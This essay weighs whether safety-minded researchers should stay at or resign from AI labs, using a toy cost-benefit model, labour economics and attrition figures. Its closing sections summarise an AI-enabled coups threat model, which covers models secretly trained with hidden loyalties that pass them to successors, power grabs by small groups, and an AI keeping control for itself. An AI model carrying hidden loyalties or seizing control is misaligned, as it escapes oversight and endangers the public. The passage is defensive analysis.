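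Alexander would prefer a global pause in AI development, which he calls Plan A, but his argument assumes that governments probably won't agree to one. The fallback is Plan C, in which the most careful companies reach dangerous capabilities first and use their lead to make the technology safer. He argues that Plan C is less likely to work if careful researchers quit those companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, disagrees with much of the essay but calls Alexander's doubt about a pause its strongest point.

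*Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) gives more practical reasons for working at a lab. Plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried researcher turns down a job there, someone equally good who "won't care about existential risk" will take it. An insider has more influence than an outsider, and can steer research towards methods that might work on far more capable systems. An insider can also resign later, which will attract more attention than never having applied.

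Much of an insider's influence is over decisions too small to reach a board. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. That work includes deciding how the model should behave when a user asks for something harmful, and a critic outside the company usually sees only the result.

Insiders also learn things outsiders can't. David Robinson spent more than three years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its main safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic saying the company's culture was broken. His case supports both staying and leaving, because he knew what to criticise from his time there but criticised it publicly only when he left.

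### The case for leaving

Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote in an essay. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson could hardly have kept writing the company's safety reports after publishing the essay.

Some employees speak bluntly without leaving, as Evan Hubinger did when he backed Coxon. But readers can't easily tell how freely an employee is speaking. Carlsmith showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

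When a researcher gives up money to leave, the exit is also harder to dismiss as publicity. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. When a Stanford professor challenged him about this, he agreed that they were "blood money" and said he liked money. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, he later pledged to donate his equity.

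A researcher who leaves withdraws their skill and reputation from a race that one careful person cannot slow down. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, reports that Coxon considers Anthropic's safety work sincere but believes that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related objection to Plan C. He argues that it amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, because both rest on the claim that "we are the good guys" and so must get there first. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a list of considerations for people choosing a job, accepts that strengthening a responsible laboratory could be good, but warns that this argument "can’t be true for all labs at once". If staff at three competing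 companies each believe that theirs is the safest, at least two groups are wrong, and all three are speeding up the race.

The most personal argument for leaving is that the job changes the person who does it. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells people who expect to influence an AI company that they are deluded and should quit. The title's prediction is too sweeping, but the mechanism is plausible. A new employee hears the company's reasoning from dozens of colleagues every week, but each colleague hears the new employee's reasoning only occasionally. Alex Turner made a similar point about Demis Hassabis's choice to work closely with Google. People whose views have drifted because of pay and friendship will probably remember being persuaded by arguments.

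Researchers who leave face pressures too. They may come to depend on audiences, donors and new friends who reward alarming statements, and they have a reason to keep believing that their sacrifice was necessary. Coxon's public doubts are more convincing because they go against that incentive.

### Putting numbers on the choice

Suppose a researcher wants to stop a dangerous launch, and count the benefit of stopping it as 100. By staying and objecting, the researcher has a chance *p* of stopping it, and by leaving publicly, a chance *q*. If the researcher leaves, a replacement does a share *s* of the same work and has a chance *r* of stopping the launch from inside. Let *W* be the harm that the researcher's ordinary work does by speeding up the project. Leaving is better when

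100*q* + 100*r* + (1 − *s*)*W* > 100*p*

The left side adds the effect of the public exit, the replacement's influence and the harmful work that no longer gets done. Suppose the researcher has a 5% chance of stopping the launch by staying and a 1% chance by leaving, while the replacement has a 1% chance and does 90% of the work. If *W* is 10, staying is worth 5 and leaving is worth 3.

| Change to the starting figures | Staying | Leaving |
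|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| A public exit has a 4% chance of stopping the launch | 5 | 6 |
| The researcher's chance from inside is only 2% | 2 | 3 |
| The replacement does only half the work | 5 | 7 |
| The replacement objects as effectively as the researcher | 5 | 7 |
| The researcher's work makes the project safer (*W* = −10) | 5 | 1 |

The effect of a public exit is the easiest of these assumptions to get wrong. Raising it from 1% to just over 3% flips the answer, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from leading laboratories since 2023, and the earlier ones had less effect than Coxon's. A researcher who expects to have as much effect as Coxon did is probably overestimating *q*.

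The last row of the table shows that the case for leaving depends on the researcher's job. Someone who makes models more capable has a stronger reason to leave than someone who finds their faults, unless the safety work mainly helps the company release dangerous models sooner. Critics of current alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, say it has this effect.

The comparison leaves out what the researcher would lose personally, and it treats staying and leaving as alternatives, although a researcher can object first and resign later. Objecting first suits someone who plans to leave publicly, but it is riskier for someone who might want to leak anonymously, because a company can easily connect a leak with the person who complained about the same problem. Astral Codex Ten adds that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document.

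### Would somebody else do the job?

The philosopher Bernard Williams examined the replacement argument in 1973, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who could get a job at a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more eagerly. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions.

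Even if only results matter, the argument depends on the labour market. When one researcher withdraws, employers offer higher pay and attract someone else, but the higher pay also makes them hire fewer people. In a simple model, the number of researchers at work falls by

*D* / (*S* + *D*)

for each one who withdraws, where *S* measures how strongly the supply of researchers responds to pay and *D* how strongly employers' demand does. If *S* is nine times *D*, the field loses a tenth of a researcher, which matches the replacement who does 90% of the work. If *S* is half of *D*, it loses two-thirds.

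Halberstadt assumes that companies can easily replace a researcher who leaves, while Alexander seems to assume the opposite when he writes that top AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable. Both could be right about different jobs, but a researcher can't use both claims to justify staying in the same job. If the company could fill the post within a month, its managers have little reason to fear a resignation, so the researcher has to influence them by persuasion. If the company would struggle to fill the post, leaving does deprive it of work.

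The argument for staying also requires that the replacement be worse than the researcher who leaves. Halberstadt says that the next person won't care about the risk. That may often be true, but a researcher who recruits for the team would know better than one who only assumes it. Without evidence about the likely candidates, the argument could excuse almost anything. A prison camp guard could use it, and the excuse would get stronger as more people became willing to take the job.

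Coordination weakens the argument that someone else would do the job, because it changes who is available. If ten people could do a job, each can truthfully say that another of the ten would take it, but this stops being true if they all refuse. However, nobody wants to refuse first. Economists have a device for this, the assurance contract, in which each person's promise takes effect only if enough others make it too. Researchers could agree to resign if 200 colleagues signed, and a lawyer could keep the names secret until then. Employers could still hire abroad or promote junior staff, so the agreement would have to cover the people who could do the work soon enough to matter.

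According to Astral Codex Ten, American law gives some protection to "concerted activity" by as few as two employees, and safety demands can qualify if they also concern working conditions, such as staffing for safety teams or the automation of researchers' own jobs. Employees who strike solely over a danger to the public can lose that protection. The law also generally excludes supervisors, which would leave out many senior researchers.

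### Staying with a red line

As a compromise, Halberstadt suggests taking the job but stating one's red lines publicly and explicitly before starting. The researcher then keeps the benefits of being inside and will find it harder to make excuses later.

Researchers who join a project intending to resign if it becomes unsafe may not follow through. In the Amsterdam experiment, students were about seven times as likely to predict that they would report an unethical request as to report one. If plans to resign failed at the same rate, only about one in seven would be carried out. If a resignation had a 10% chance of stopping a launch, a researcher who joined planning to resign would then have about a 1.5% chance of stopping it that way. Promising publicly to resign should make researchers more likely to do it, though nobody has measured by how much.

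The wording of a promise to leave also matters, because "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is vague enough to fit almost anything. A researcher could instead promise to resign within 30 days if the company releases a model that failed the company's test for helping to make biological weapons, or if it stops publishing the test results. The company could still rewrite the test, as Google rewrote its AI principles, so it would help to name someone outside the company to judge whether the condition had been met. The researcher might also learn something that justifies changing the condition, and could say in advance what evidence would count.

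A researcher can also publish a short statement every six months explaining why they have decided to stay. This makes them decide again even when nothing dramatic has happened, though after a few rounds it could become a formality.

A researcher can't act on a red line without knowing that the company has crossed it. Joe Rogero raises this problem in *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, where he considers whether engineers should join a laboratory to sound the alarm in an emergency. He expects companies to reserve crucial information for senior staff and to restrict it further as the stakes rise. He adds that a person can sound the alarm only once and needs clear evidence to do it. His objections apply most strongly to junior engineers and less to someone in Robinson's position.

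### Who is left after the resignations

Resignations also change how many of the staff would object to a dangerous directive. In a hypothetical laboratory of 1,000 people, 200 would object. Every year, 30% of the objectors and 10% of the others leave, and the laboratory fills every vacancy. If a tenth of the recruits would object, the number of objectors falls to 154 after one year and about 97 after three.

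Albert Hirschman worried that exit weakens voice, and this could happen at the laboratory without its managers punishing anyone. Graduates who refuse to apply because they are worried make the problem worse by lowering the share of objectors among recruits. But resignations can also persuade people who stay. In this example, the first year's resignations would have to turn 46 other employees into objectors to make up for the loss. Coxon's resignation may have revealed more people who already objected than it persuaded to object.

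When researchers leave over safety, the more cautious ones can also become concentrated at particular companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, finds Anthropic's technical staff noticeably more aware of the dangers than people at other laboratories, although he considers even their understanding inadequate. The difference is consistent with cautious researchers having moved there. But Anthropic's founders also gave OpenAI one of its strongest competitors, so leaving for a safer laboratory may have sped up the AI race.

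### When a laboratory needs fewer people

A threat to leave works only while the company needs people. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company said in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

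The companies reported these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Writing most of the code is also not the same as deciding which experiments to run. In November, METR published a report on how fast AI was accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that many people responded by expecting dramatic advances sooner, and he thinks they adjusted their forecasts too far.

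If an AI system could do the researcher's whole job without ever objecting, *s* would be 1 and *r* would be 0 in the worked comparison. If managers then listened less and *p* fell to 1%, the value of staying would fall from 5 to 1, and the value of leaving from 3 to 1. The researcher could still tell the public what was happening, but withdrawing their labour would no longer hurt the company.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same reasoning to whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the state. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their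 consent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey only him. A few people at a laboratory could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model might pass on that loyalty when it helped build its successors. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, hacking or weapons design. They recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the strongest systems among several parties.

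Human refusal could have prevented abuses that nobody recorded, because a leader who expects people to refuse may never give the order. Recorded cases may therefore understate how reliable a check refusal has been. At Google DeepMind, for example, most staff stayed after the Pentagon agreement, and the departures of Turner and others did not reverse it.

AI systems might also refuse more consistently than people do. If a company trains a model not to help anyone seize power, every copy should behave similarly, whereas a general can usually replace a reluctant officer with a willing one. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal, and a government might demand that they do. The appeals court in Washington has already allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic partly because of what Claude refuses to do.

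An AI capable of taking over a country for a would-be dictator might keep control for itself. That risk should deter a cautious plotter, but perhaps not a desperate one. Armies also still need people to drive, guard and repair things, whereas research is mostly done on computers, so laboratory staff may lose the power to refuse orders years before soldiers do.

Researchers who stay can use their current power to make refusal depend less on them. They could insist on outside checks for hidden loyalties, or on a rule that several people must approve any change to what a model refuses to do. If they save their threat to resign for a later emergency, the company may be able to carry on without them by then.
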